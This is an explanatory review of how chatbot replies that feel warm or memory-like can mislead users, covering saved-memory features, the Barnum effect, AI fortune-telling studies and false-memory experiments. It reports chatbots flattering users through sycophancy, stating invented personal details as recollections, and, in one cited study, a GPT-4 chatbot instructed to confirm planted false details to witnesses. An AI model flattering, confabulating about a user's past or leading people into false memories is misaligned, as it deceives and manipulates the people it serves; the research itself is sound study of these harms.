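# Psychological and relational harms from emotionally resonant and memory-like chatbot replies

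## What these replies are, how they are made, and what would count as benefit

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a vast body of writing how text tends to continue. People use chatbots for practical tasks such as code, recipes and tax forms, but also to talk about grief, marriage and childhood. Replies on these personal subjects are often vivid and warm, and some read as though the chatbot had known the user for years. An *emotionally resonant reply* is chatbot text that moves the user by its imagery, warmth or apparent understanding, whether or not it is accurate. A *memory-like reply* is chatbot text worded as a recollection, either of earlier exchanges with the user or of the user's own past. The same sentence can be both. The possible harms begin when people take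 such text for fact, affection or therapy.

Makers offer chatbots for different purposes. Therapy chatbots, such as Wysa and the now defunct Woebot, are meant to treat or relieve mental health problems. Clinicians help design them, and much of their text is scripted. Companion chatbots such as Replika offer friendship or romance. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can be used for almost any task, and many people talk to them about personal troubles. A psychiatry editorial, *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), cites survey data suggesting that more Americans may now get mental health support from ChatGPT than from any other single provider.

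In an invented case, a man mentions to a general-purpose chatbot that his father is dead. Months later he writes that he keeps putting off leaving a job he dislikes, and the reply includes the sentence "Part of you is still the child waiting at the window."

This could be a fact from the record. Perhaps the man wrote in an earlier chat that he used to sit at the front window until his father's car pulled in, and the software stored that. It could be an inference. If the record holds only the death, the sentence amounts to a guess, which may be right, that he lost his father young and has found endings hard ever since. It could be a metaphor with no actual window in it, which could be apt or clumsy but not false. Or it could be a detail of his childhood that the software made up.

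Researchers often call such an invention a confabulation, a term from the study of human memory for a confident false story that fills a gap in knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term for errors that persist however the question is varied, probably because the model lacks the relevant information. It distinguishes these from errors a model makes even though it can answer an equivalent question correctly. If the window sentence is an invention, it is a confabulation in this sense, because rephrasing the question could not supply a childhood that nobody recorded.

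All four readings share one wording. The sentence has no "you told me in March" in it, no "perhaps", no "it is as if". The word "still" even presupposes that the child did once wait. So the man turns to the only other source he has, his own memory, and most people can find a window there. (Psychologists know a related weakness as the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself in particular.)

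Professional training does not always protect users. *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (Blashki, 2026) describes how its author, a doctor, asked an AI assistant about a child's rash. The reply ended by asking whether the child was a patient or one of his grandchildren. He does have grandchildren, so this detail was a fact from the record. ChatGPT had also given him a summary of his year, with recurring themes and a picture of objects that supposedly stood for his life. The summary was a product of selection and interpretation, but he still "accepted it without question".

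### How the sentence comes about

A language model performs one operation over and over. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. If c stands for all the text in front of the model at the start, the probability of a reply made up of the tokens x1 to xn is

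P(x1, …, xn | c) = P(x1 | c) × P(x2 | c, x1) × … × P(xn | c, x1, …, xn−1)

Nearly everything specific to this user has to enter through c, which typically contains the company's standing instructions, any notes the software has added, the conversation so far and the latest message. The rest comes from training on a broad range of human writing, including memoirs and novels in which dead fathers and waiting children appear together. That is enough to make the window a likely continuation. The model doesn't look up the man's childhood to produce this detail, and couldn't unless somebody had written it down where the model or the software could reach it.

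*Saved memory* consists of notes or summaries of earlier conversations that the software stores and inserts into later ones, which changes what c contains. It is a main tool of *personalisation*, which means adapting replies to information held about the individual user. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) divide the work into four operations, each of which can fail: extracting notes from a conversation, updating old notes, retrieving the relevant ones, and using them to generate an answer. They tested six memory tools that developers build into their own products, using long synthetic dialogues. In all five tools whose notes they could inspect, the accuracy of the extracted notes was below 62%.

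In one test, Chen and colleagues planted false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. On the shorter dialogues, the tools ignored between 45% and 81% of these details, depending on the tool, and stored the rest. A detail that a chatbot invents in one conversation can therefore be saved and later repeated as fact. The rates come from developer tools and artificial dialogues, so they do not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude, but the same error can occur in any software that records what the chatbot says as well as what the user says.

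In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European law and donated it. In 96% of cases, the researchers could find no request from the user to remember anything. Just over half of the notes (52%) recorded something psychological, such as a wish, a belief or a feeling, including one user's fear of failure in career decisions. A second model compared each note with the user's full history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings are unfair because the second model could not see files that users had uploaded. Most notes were faithful, but the list mixed facts with inferences before ChatGPT drew on it for any reply. For example, a user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" acquired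 a note stating that he liked Nirvana.

### Saved memory in the main products, late 2026

Dash and colleagues studied a list of separate notes, a design that OpenAI now labels "legacy". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement launched in 2026, a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past conversations and updates it over time. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the process can also draw on saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary, but it may omit details, and the "Sources" that sometimes appear below a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Users who check can therefore confirm that a statement came from the record, but they cannot rule this out just because no source appears.

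Anthropic has changed Claude's memory in the opposite direction. The older version wrote a daily synthesis of the user's chats. The current one, as Anthropic explains in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, saves individual topics during the conversation, and the user can open, edit or delete each. Memory is on by default for individual plans. It leaves out health, religious beliefs and "other similar areas" unless the user opts in, but it is unclear whether this covers a bereavement. When Claude refers to a past chat, it links to the original. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved note can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, so the user may no longer have the best means of checking it.

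Gemini generates "personalised insights" from past chats and may use sensitive information that the user provided there, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Eligible users can edit a summary, and Google warns users against relying on Gemini for diagnosis or treatment. The feature is on by default in the UK, according to Google's announcement *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Meta shares remembered details across accounts that the user has linked. Replika displays some memories in a tab and keeps others in a "deeper system" that draws on patterns across the user's conversations. It advises users to upvote correct recollections to reinforce them. Because users judge accuracy themselves, they can also reinforce a false recollection that they have come to believe.

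### Why the replies lean towards warmth and agreement

Once a model can continue text, companies train it further on human judgements. People compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. If raters prefer replies that agree with them or comfort them, the chatbot drifts towards agreement and comfort without anyone intending it. The result is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy about facts, judgements and feelings, and points out that a sycophantic reply can be accurate but is still at fault because it aims to please. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* gives a harsher account, in which companies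 optimise chatbots to keep people talking. This conflates approval with time spent, since a person can approve of a reply without returning to the chatbot, and a company can train on approval without training on time spent.

Saved memory seems to add to the problem. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models with memory systems deferred to users' misconceptions more than models that simply reread the earlier chats, and much of the increase arose when the software extracted notes from those chats. A plausible reason is that a note keeps the user's belief but drops the discussion around it. *PersistBench* (2026) defines the resulting fault, memory-induced sycophancy, as letting a stored belief or trait sway the answer to a question to which it is irrelevant.

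People have responded emotionally to much simpler programs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. It also produced memory-like replies by storing some of the user's phrases containing "my" and, when it later found no keyword, bringing one back with an opening such as "Earlier you said your". Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Her interest did not come from any knowledge the program had of her. Weizenbaum was appalled that some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as the beginning of automated treatment, and by 1976 he was insisting that no computer could "confront genuine human problems in human terms".

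### What could go wrong for the user

The most straightforward harm is *mistaken belief*, in which the user comes to believe something false about themselves, another person or the world. This can be a *false memory*, a sincere recollection of something that did not happen or happened differently. Researchers can establish that a memory is false only if they know what did happen, and nobody knows this for most childhoods.

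*Emotional dependence* means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that its absence causes distress or that it crowds out other support. Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, since a person can talk to a chatbot every evening and miss it very little when it is unavailable. *Weakened human relationships* overlap with dependence but need separate evidence that chatbot use has reduced the time a person spends with other people or their candour with them. This is hard to show because people who are already lonely may seek out chatbots.

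A user may also suffer *distress at loss* when a company alters, restricts or closes a chatbot, even if the attachment had helped them until then. *Delayed care* occurs when someone who would have seen a clinician puts it off because the chats already feel like treatment. How much the delay harms the patient depends on the illness, and is the same whichever legal definition of treatment applies.

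### What would count as benefit

A claim that a chatbot helps people falls into one of four categories. The chatbot is *shown to help* if a sound comparison finds that users do better, on an outcome that matters, than similar people without it. It is *shown to harm* if they do worse. *Shown not to help* is just as hard to establish, because the comparison has to be large enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit. A small trial that finds no clear difference does not rule one out. Everything else is *untested*, however popular, which implies neither that it is harmful nor that it is harmless. Each category applies only to a particular product, outcome and group of people. A chatbot might lift low mood over a month and deepen dependence over a year, and good results for a scripted therapy chatbot provide very little evidence about a general-purpose one with saved memory.

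A sound comparison usually starts with *random assignment*, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot. If people choose for themselves, those who pick the chatbot may differ from those who don't. Many would also have improved anyway, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later gap too large to be due to chance reflects what the groups received.

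What a trial can show depends heavily on what the comparison group received. A *waitlist control* group gets nothing while it waits, whereas an *active control* group gets another plausible activity, such as keeping a journal. If chatbot users improve more than a waitlist group, the chatbot is better than waiting, but some of the gain may come from hope, attention or a daily routine, which a journal might also provide. The 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers, found a reduction in depressive symptoms compared with a waitlist, so it does not show whether Therabot works better than a journal.

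Researchers often report the size of a gap as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the chatbot group finishes 3 points better than the control group. Then d is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5. A d of about 0.2 is usually called small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average person in the better group does better than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. At a d of 0.5, the figure is about 69%.

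Liking a chatbot is different from benefiting from it. Therabot's users reported a bond with it similar to the one people form with a human therapist, but that does not itself show that they recovered. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded well to flattery from a computer even when they recognised it as insincere. Developers also train general-purpose chatbots partly to raise their ratings, so high ratings are to be expected whether or not anybody gets better. The man in the invented case may well give his reply five stars. That would be fair evidence that the sentence moved him, but no evidence that he ever waited at a window or will be any less stuck next month.

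## Why a vivid or personal reply can feel true: theory and laboratory tests

The man in the invented case may well recognise himself in the child at the window. People usually take that feeling to mean that somebody has understood them, but psychologists have known since the 1940s how to produce it with generic text. Most of their experiments predate chatbots, and only a few of the results have been tested with AI.

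### Statements that fit almost anyone

In 1948 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his 39 students a supposedly individual personality sketch and asked them to rate its accuracy from zero to five. All the sketches were identical. Forer had adapted the text from a newsstand horoscope, and it included the claims that the student had a great deal of unused capacity and sometimes doubted past decisions. According to Gotlib, in *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem*, the average rating was 4.26. About 41% of the students gave the sketch a five, and only a few rated it below four.

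When Forer published the demonstration in 1949, he called the error the "fallacy of personal validation". That name is more exact than "Barnum effect" because it describes the mistake, which was to treat the description's fit as evidence that Forer knew anything about the students in particular. The students were right about themselves, since most of them probably did doubt some of their decisions.

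Later psychologists varied the set-up. Reviewing their work in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) reports that people rate the same description more favourably when they believe somebody wrote it for them. They also find a description truer, and its writer more skilled, when it is flattering. Personalisation did not have this effect in one experiment that Lee cites, where people rated personalised film recommendations slightly lower than non-personalised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

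How much should a feeling of recognition count? There are two hypotheses about a reply that feels right: the chatbot has picked up something particular about the user, or it has produced a line that suits most people. Suppose that 95% of people would accept a truly perceptive statement about themselves and 85% would accept a generic one. These figures are invented, but the second is not far from what happened in Forer's class. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the user's "that is so me" favours the first hypothesis over the second:

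0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 1.12

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. A user who begins at even odds (1 to 1) ends at 1.12 to 1, a probability of about 53% (1.12 / 2.12). The user may be deeply moved but has learned almost nothing about whether the chatbot is perceptive.

A "no" would be far more informative. Only 5% of people would reject the perceptive statement, against 15% for the generic one, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers a 50% probability to 25%. A "yes" can also be informative if the statement is risky. If only 10% of people would accept some detail by chance, the ratio rises to 9.5 and a 50% probability becomes about 90%, provided that the user had not already told the chatbot the detail. Vivid wording can make a safe guess seem risky. The window sentence includes a child, a place and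 an action, but nearly everyone has waited at a window at some point in childhood.

### The client does the rest

Cold reading, long used by psychics to make a living, is the art of persuading strangers that one knows all about them. The psychologist Ray Hyman explained the method in a 1977 article that Gotlib summarises. It works because people are more alike than they think, because the same few transitions in life cause most of their problems, and because most clients want somebody to listen. The cold reader only has to make the reading seem to fit the client, and Hyman observed that clients then supply whatever is missing. Understanding any sentence requires people to fill gaps from memory and context, so he did not attribute this to stupidity. Clients keep filling gaps even when the cold reader has no real message to convey.

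Hyman also advised being confident, keeping stock phrases ready, fishing for information, listening well and flattering the client. Gotlib argues that ChatGPT does nearly all of this without effort. The comparison is partly right, and the training that pushes chatbots towards agreement helps to explain the flattery. But Gotlib overstates the similarity by claiming that chatbots always tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot in a typed conversation also cannot watch the client's face, which is a large part of a good psychic's skill. The comparison concerns only style and does not show that chatbot users respond as a psychic's clients do.

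Stage performers call it hot reading when they research a client beforehand. A chatbot with saved memory can combine this with guessing, so that a true detail from the record makes a guess in the same sentence seem more credible.

In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) showed how little information ChatGPT needs to write a reply that sounds personal. In October 2024 people were sharing a prompt that asked ChatGPT to name one thing about them, based on all their interactions, that they might not know themselves. Willison tried it and printed his stored notes beside the answer. There were only a few, about his programming in Python on a Mac, his speaking and consulting about software, his several open-source projects, and a test version of a website he was setting up. From these, ChatGPT described him as having a "consistent focus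 on blending efficiency with creativity" and a natural talent for making tools "both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful".

Almost any programmer with a few projects might accept that description, though Willison did not ask any others. He ran an informal test on one person, who had mostly kept the memory feature off, and he acknowledged that someone with a longer and more personal history might get a better-grounded answer. ChatGPT's newer memory makes that more likely, but it also makes it harder to repeat the comparison that exposed the trick, because the readable summary may be incomplete.

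A warning does not always prevent a false belief. Gotlib describes experiments by the psychologist Gustav Kuhn in which a performer used hidden electronics and some cold reading to imitate a psychic. Kuhn told half of the audience beforehand that the man was a magician, and many of them still concluded that he had psychic powers. That conclusion was associated with belief in the paranormal. A notice that chatbots make mistakes may do equally little to persuade a user who already feels known, but Kuhn's audience had just watched an impressive trick, and an ordinary chat offers nothing so baffling.

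### An experiment with fictitious AI predictions

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the closest AI counterpart to Forer's demonstration. The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of the 238 who finished and passed attention checks. Participants gave the time and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. They then read three predictions about their future as investors, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality profile and one on an AI model's analysis of their behaviour.

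In fact, the researchers had prepared all the predictions in advance, with some help from ChatGPT, and ignored participants' answers. They randomly assigned participants to receive either good news (they were rational investors who could expect above-average returns) or bad news (they were impulsive and could expect below-average returns). Each group had 119 people.

For women with a bachelor's degree, the statistical model's reference group, the favourable AI prediction had an estimated validity score of about 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The astrological prediction scored 0.66 points lower than the AI one, and the personality prediction about the same. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, and this drop did not clearly differ between the three sources. In a second analysis of the same data, Lee found that participants rated favourable predictions 36% more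 valid and 42% more personalised than unfavourable ones, although neither kind was personalised. Because participants were randomly assigned a favourable or unfavourable prediction, the difference shows that a pleasant message made people feel more strongly that it was about them.

Lee and colleagues' main finding was that people who believed the AI prediction also tended to believe the astrological one, which they call "rational superstition". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the examples Lee prints, the three predictions open differently but then make the same claims in nearly the same words. Participants who thought of themselves as rational investors had good reason to agree with all three.

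A separate questionnaire on paranormal beliefs provides better support. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points higher on average. People with a more analytical thinking style did not give detectably lower ratings, and if anything their ratings were higher.

Lee describes the predictions as demonstrably false, but some participants presumably are rational investors. The experiment shows that people accept predictions that have no basis in their data, not that they accept false ones. It also included no well-founded prediction for comparison, so it cannot show whether people can tell perceptive text from generic text. And it tested the label "AI" on a few prepared paragraphs, whereas a chatbot responds to the user and adjusts. Nobody appears to have published the obvious next experiment, in which people rate a live chatbot's description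 of them alongside one it wrote for a stranger, without knowing which is which.

### The feeling of insight

Recognition sometimes feels like the "aha" of solving a puzzle. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tested whether that feeling can make an unrelated claim seem truer. They showed people general statements such as "people's core qualities are fixed" and had them solve anagrams at the same time. In the first experiment, which had 3,000 participants including a replication, people rated the statements as truer when they had solved the anagram and also felt an aha, even though solving an anagram provides no evidence for the statement. A second experiment with 1,564 participants found that the effect occurred only when people experienced the statement and the aha together.

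Understanding a metaphor is somewhat like solving an anagram. The man must work out what a child at a window has to do with a job he dislikes, and he may decide that he has been waiting for somebody's permission to leave. He feels the pleasure of working this out while reading a claim about his childhood. If the result of Laukkonen and colleagues carries over from anagrams to chatbot metaphors, the claim will seem truer to him just because the two coincide. This is an analogy, and it still needs its own experiment.

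People can also feel a sudden insight when their answer is wrong. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports two experiments in which participants saw words on a theme and then tried to solve anagrams. Some anagrams looked like a word that fit the theme but had a different solution. Many participants gave the wrong word and felt they had an insight, and the second experiment showed that this required both the theme and the visual similarity. These false insights were also associated with false memories of the wrong words. A long conversation about a dead father might prime a chatbot user in much the same way, so that a reply feels like an insight merely because it resembles one.

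There is, however, good evidence that a feeling of insight can indicate a correct solution. *The Aha! Glow* reviews studies of anagrams, magic tricks, ambiguous pictures and other puzzles, in which solutions that came with this feeling were more often correct than those people reached by methodical analysis. *What about False Insights?* found that correct solutions also brought stronger feelings of pleasure and certainty than incorrect ones. The feeling of insight seems to track how well an idea fits with what a person already knows.

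For an anagram, this is nearly the same as being right, because all the letters are given and only one arrangement makes a word. But a statement about one's own past, such as "I have been waiting for permission," may fit everything the man knows about himself, and may even be true, while the window is invented. He can't use his aha feeling to tell the interpretation from the detail that came with it.

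A reply's wording can help it seem profound even when it contains no insight. In 2015 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people sentences that a computer had randomly assembled from fashionable abstract words, so that they were grammatical but had no intended meaning. On average, participants rated them between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. This is only loosely relevant to chatbots, because a language model produces words that suit the conversation and most of its metaphors mean something. It may apply best to replies about wholeness, inner truth and becoming, in which it is hard to find any claim that could be wrong.

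### Fortune-telling with chatbots in China

Fortune-telling is a good setting for studying these mechanisms because birth dates and tarot cards contain no information about the future. When a reading seems accurate to users, the reason must be what they typed, luck or their own interpretation. Three studies published in 2026 examined people in China who ask general-purpose chatbots, especially the Chinese model DeepSeek, to tell their fortunes. Many use Bazi, a traditional system based on the date and hour of birth.

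Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. They used a language model to classify the posts and comments by attitude, after comparing its classifications with those of human coders on a sample. About 43% expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Of those that took a side, 71% expressed belief. These figures do not measure opinion in China, or even among users. Li and colleagues point out that sceptics rarely join such discussions and that people are more likely to post about a reading that seemed strikingly accurate than about one that failed.

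Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, found a more guarded audience. They coded 1,045 posts from RedNote and Weibo, another large platform, for both attitude to the practice and trust in the results. Some 61% of the posts were positive about the practice but only 28% expressed trust in the results, so many people evidently enjoy readings that they only half believe. Another 36% were sceptical, often because the poster suspected the chatbot of saying nice things on purpose, and 6% expressed outright distrust.

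One of Li and colleagues' interviewees called DeepSeek "incredibly accurate" because of her boyfriend's experience with it. He drew tarot cards and asked it whether he had picked up any traffic violations that day. Sometimes it answered that he was fine, and at other times that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write a ticket. Both answers would seem right on any day without a ticket, which is most days.

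Both research teams attribute the perceived accuracy to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and remember whatever supports an existing belief. They are probably right, but neither team tested this explanation, for example by swapping readings between users to see whether a stranger's fitted equally well. Some of the reported successes are also too specific for the Barnum effect alone to explain. One user, for instance, wrote that the chatbot knew about a change of school in the fourth grade. Luck and selection can account for such cases. If thousands of people receive readings full of guesses, a few precise guesses will be correct, and people post about those.

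Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 users and spent three weeks observing online communities, from which they gathered 1,842 posts and other interactions. Some users repeated a question, perhaps with small changes, until they liked the answer. "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it," a business owner told them. If each reading has a 30% chance of suiting the user, the chance that at least one in five will suit is

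1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

After five attempts, then, a user is likely to get a satisfying answer whether or not the chatbot has any insight. Some of the people whom Li and colleagues observed instead repeated their questions to check whether the answers agreed, and lost faith when the same birth data produced different fortunes. Repetition is a sound test as long as users count the failures instead of fooling themselves by discarding them.

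The evidence about decisions is thinner. Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 users and had them try a reading during the interview. Before and after the reading, 17 of them rated, from 0 to 100%, their confidence in an outcome or their likelihood of making a decision. Five ratings did not change. The average change was 9.53 points and the largest was 30, though it is unclear whether the average includes the five unchanged ratings. The study had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers.

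Participants mostly reported that they relied on their own judgement, their finances and their families. Lin and colleagues conclude that the readings influenced the timing of decisions more than their direction. This understates the effect in some cases, because a delay can mean an extra year in a bad job. One participant who was seriously considering resignation asked about career prospects, was told not to quit in 2025, and stayed. Another suspended investments. But the advice against quitting matched worries the participant already had, so they might have stayed without it, and we can't determine that from an interview.

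### Can a generic reply still be useful?

Willison's post annoyed some readers, who objected to being told that their insights were junk. On reflection, he partly agreed with them, arguing that most people find introspection difficult and that even two sentences attached to a star sign can help them begin. The fortune-telling interviews contain examples. One of Lin and colleagues' participants responded to the warning "pay attention to your kidneys" by resolving to go to bed earlier. Another, who was miserable at work, followed a suggestion to treat the office as an "observation game" and reported feeling less drained by office politics. A student preparing for an entrance exam told Li and colleagues that the readings made her less anxious even though she did not believe them.

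This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a prompt for reflection does not need to be true. But if the benefit comes from the user's own thinking rather than from the appearance of personal insight, an openly generic question should work equally well. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with a similar problem to read either "Part of you is still the child waiting at the window" or "Is there anything you are waiting for?", then comparing how many in each group had acted on the problem a month later. None of the three fortune-telling studies made such a comparison, so the reported benefits remain untested.

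Until somebody does, the question has a clear advantage over the statement, because it doesn't describe a childhood that the man might come to believe he had. The defence also works better when the stakes are low. An arbitrary starting point hardly matters if the user's reflection ends in a harmless resolution, such as one about bedtime, but if it ends in a decision about a job or a marriage, the user needs to know whether the chatbot had any grounds for what it wrote.

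Willison recommended that people read everything ChatGPT had stored about them before asking for an insight. When he did so, "the illusion instantly fell apart". The advice is good, but users have little reason to check a reply that feels true.

### When every view meets with approval

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the problem could go deeper than a failure to check, because a chatbot that constantly validates its users damages the process by which people find out that they are wrong. The paper begins from the claim that emotions move people to act and direct their attention to what seems important. Like beliefs, emotions can be out of proportion to the facts, and people adjust them partly through the reactions of others. For example, a friend may think that an insult was a joke, or a sister may be unimpressed by a grand plan.

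A sycophantic chatbot removes this resistance while still appearing to offer an outside view, and it echoes and amplifies the user's anger or enthusiasm. Ifländer and colleagues argue that if this goes on long enough, users' emotional responses come to reflect the chatbot's influence more than their own history and values, a condition they call "affective self-alienation". Users have trouble detecting it because the altered feelings seem as authentic as the old ones did. Feelings also guide attention, so users may not notice what they have stopped caring about. Ordinary training does not correct this because raters judge single replies, while the damage builds up over many.

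Likelihood ratios make the first part of the argument more precise. Suppose a candid friend approves of 90% of a user's good plans and 30% of the bad ones. The friend's approval has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the probability that a plan is good from 50% to 75%. A chatbot that approves of 95% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones has a ratio of about 1.06, so its approval raises the probability from 50% to only 51%. The two may be equally encouraging to hear. Users who know how freely the chatbot approves can discount its approval, but those who treat it like the friend's will become too confident.

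Much therefore depends on whether people discount a chatbot's flattery. Seventeen of Lin and colleagues' 20 interviewees noticed that the chatbot was catering to them, which suggests that many people can recognize it. But two of the 20 said they expected or welcomed this because it gave them confidence, and flattery can please even people who recognize it. Ifländer and colleagues also cite a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief, and warnings do not remove the danger.

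The argument also depends on the chatbot displacing other sources of correction. Someone who chats for ten minutes a day and lives with an outspoken family will still hear plenty of disagreement. Validation sometimes moves people closer to the truth, as when someone who underrates their own work hears that it is good. But a sycophantic chatbot does this only by accident, and may just as readily agree that the work is bad.

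*Affective AI Safety* is a conceptual paper with no new data, and its account of self-alienation is difficult to test. If the altered feelings seem authentic to users, their reports that they are fine are not evidence against the account, which risks fitting any answer they give. Testing it requires a measure that doesn't rely on how users feel about themselves. Researchers could, for example, ask people in the middle of a quarrel to predict how the other person would describe it, then ask the other person. If months of constant validation spoil the feedback, heavy users' predictions should become less accurate over time than those of similar people whose chatbot sometimes disagrees with them.

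## Experiments on memory: statements about the user's past, and systems that remember the user

A reply like the one about the window could change what the man remembers of his childhood. A chatbot that keeps a record of him could also become harder to give up, even if everything it writes is accurate. Either effect could occur without the other. For example, he could pick up a false memory from a chatbot that he never opens again. Researchers have tested the two effects with different experiments, and so far the results give more cause for concern about false memories than about attachment to a system that remembers.

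### How suggestion gets into memory

In the 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues found that misleading information can change how people later describe an event they witnessed. Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect*. In one experiment, people who watched film of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on the verb in the question, such as "smashed" or "contacted". People remember an event by rebuilding it from whatever traces remain, so they can pick up a detail from a question, forget its source, and later mistake it for something they saw.

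Whole events are harder to implant. In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults short descriptions of events from their childhood, supposedly supplied by family members. The researchers had made up one of them, about getting lost in a shopping mall. Participants tried to recall each event in writing and then in interviews. A quarter claimed some memory of getting lost in the mall, though they rated it as less clear than their true memories. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, stress how much pressure this method puts on participants. Researchers supply the place, the emotion and the ending, attribute the story to a trusted relative, present it after true stories, and repeatedly ask participants to recall it.

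Psychologists disagree about how often the method produces false memories. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the study with 123 people and classified 35% as having a full or partial false memory, but only 14% of participants reported remembering the event. Andrews and Brewin recoded the same data and found that about half of the supposed false memories contained something that may really have happened, such as getting lost in a different shop. Under stricter criteria, only 4% of participants had a false memory. *Still Lost in the Mall* disputes the lower figure on the grounds that memory is reconstructive, so false memories should be expected to include pieces of real experience. Szojka and colleagues add that the coders agreed only moderately in both analyses, which is a reason to distrust any exact rate.

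The mixed case is the main concern for chatbot users. The man did lose his father, so he only has to attach that loss to some real memory of a window. He might also accept the sentence without remembering anything, because he reasons that he must have waited there. That would be a false belief rather than a false memory, but it could influence his decision about the job just as much. *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) describes evidence that highly plausible events are more likely to produce false beliefs, but only when they are suggested to have happened once. If this applies to chatbots, it would be easier to convince the man that he waited at the window one evening than that he did so habitually.

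### Chatbots that mislead witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, tested the misinformation effect with chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, then had them play Pac-Man for a few minutes as a distraction. They randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups. The control group took the final memory test without any prior questioning. The survey group first answered 25 yes-or-no questions on a form, five of which contained false information. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

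The other two groups answered the same questions from what the researchers described as an AI police chatbot. A scripted version only asked the questions. A generative version, running on GPT-4, also commented on each answer, with instructions to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. One participant wrote that they were not sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. In the final test, the participant reported having seen one.

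The table gives the share of the five planted details that participants accepted.

| Group | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% figure means that the average participant accepted 1.82 of the five details. It does not mean that the chatbot misled 36.4% of people, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. The generative chatbot clearly misled participants more than the scripted one did, and the scripted one did not clearly differ from the survey. The effect therefore probably came mostly from the generative chatbot's comments on people's answers, with little contribution from the chat format itself.

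After a week, the people who had talked to the generative chatbot accepted about as many false details as before, but the control group accepted nearly twice as many as it had before, so the gap between the groups shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. Chan and colleagues suggest that people without a chatbot increasingly confused their sources over time. The first memory test may also have contributed. It asked everyone about the planted details, and its question about whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo was the control group's first suggestion that there might have been one.

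Chan and colleagues also report that the generative chatbot's users were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and remained more confident than that group a week later. The scoring weakens this finding. Participants answered the test on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Any answer above 4 counted as a false memory, and its confidence score was the answer minus 4. Every false memory therefore scored at least 1, so the control group's average of 0.475 is possible only if it included people with no false memories as zeros. Part of the difference in confidence thus reflects how many false memories each group had. A hesitant 5 from someone deferring to the police chatbot also counted as a false memory.

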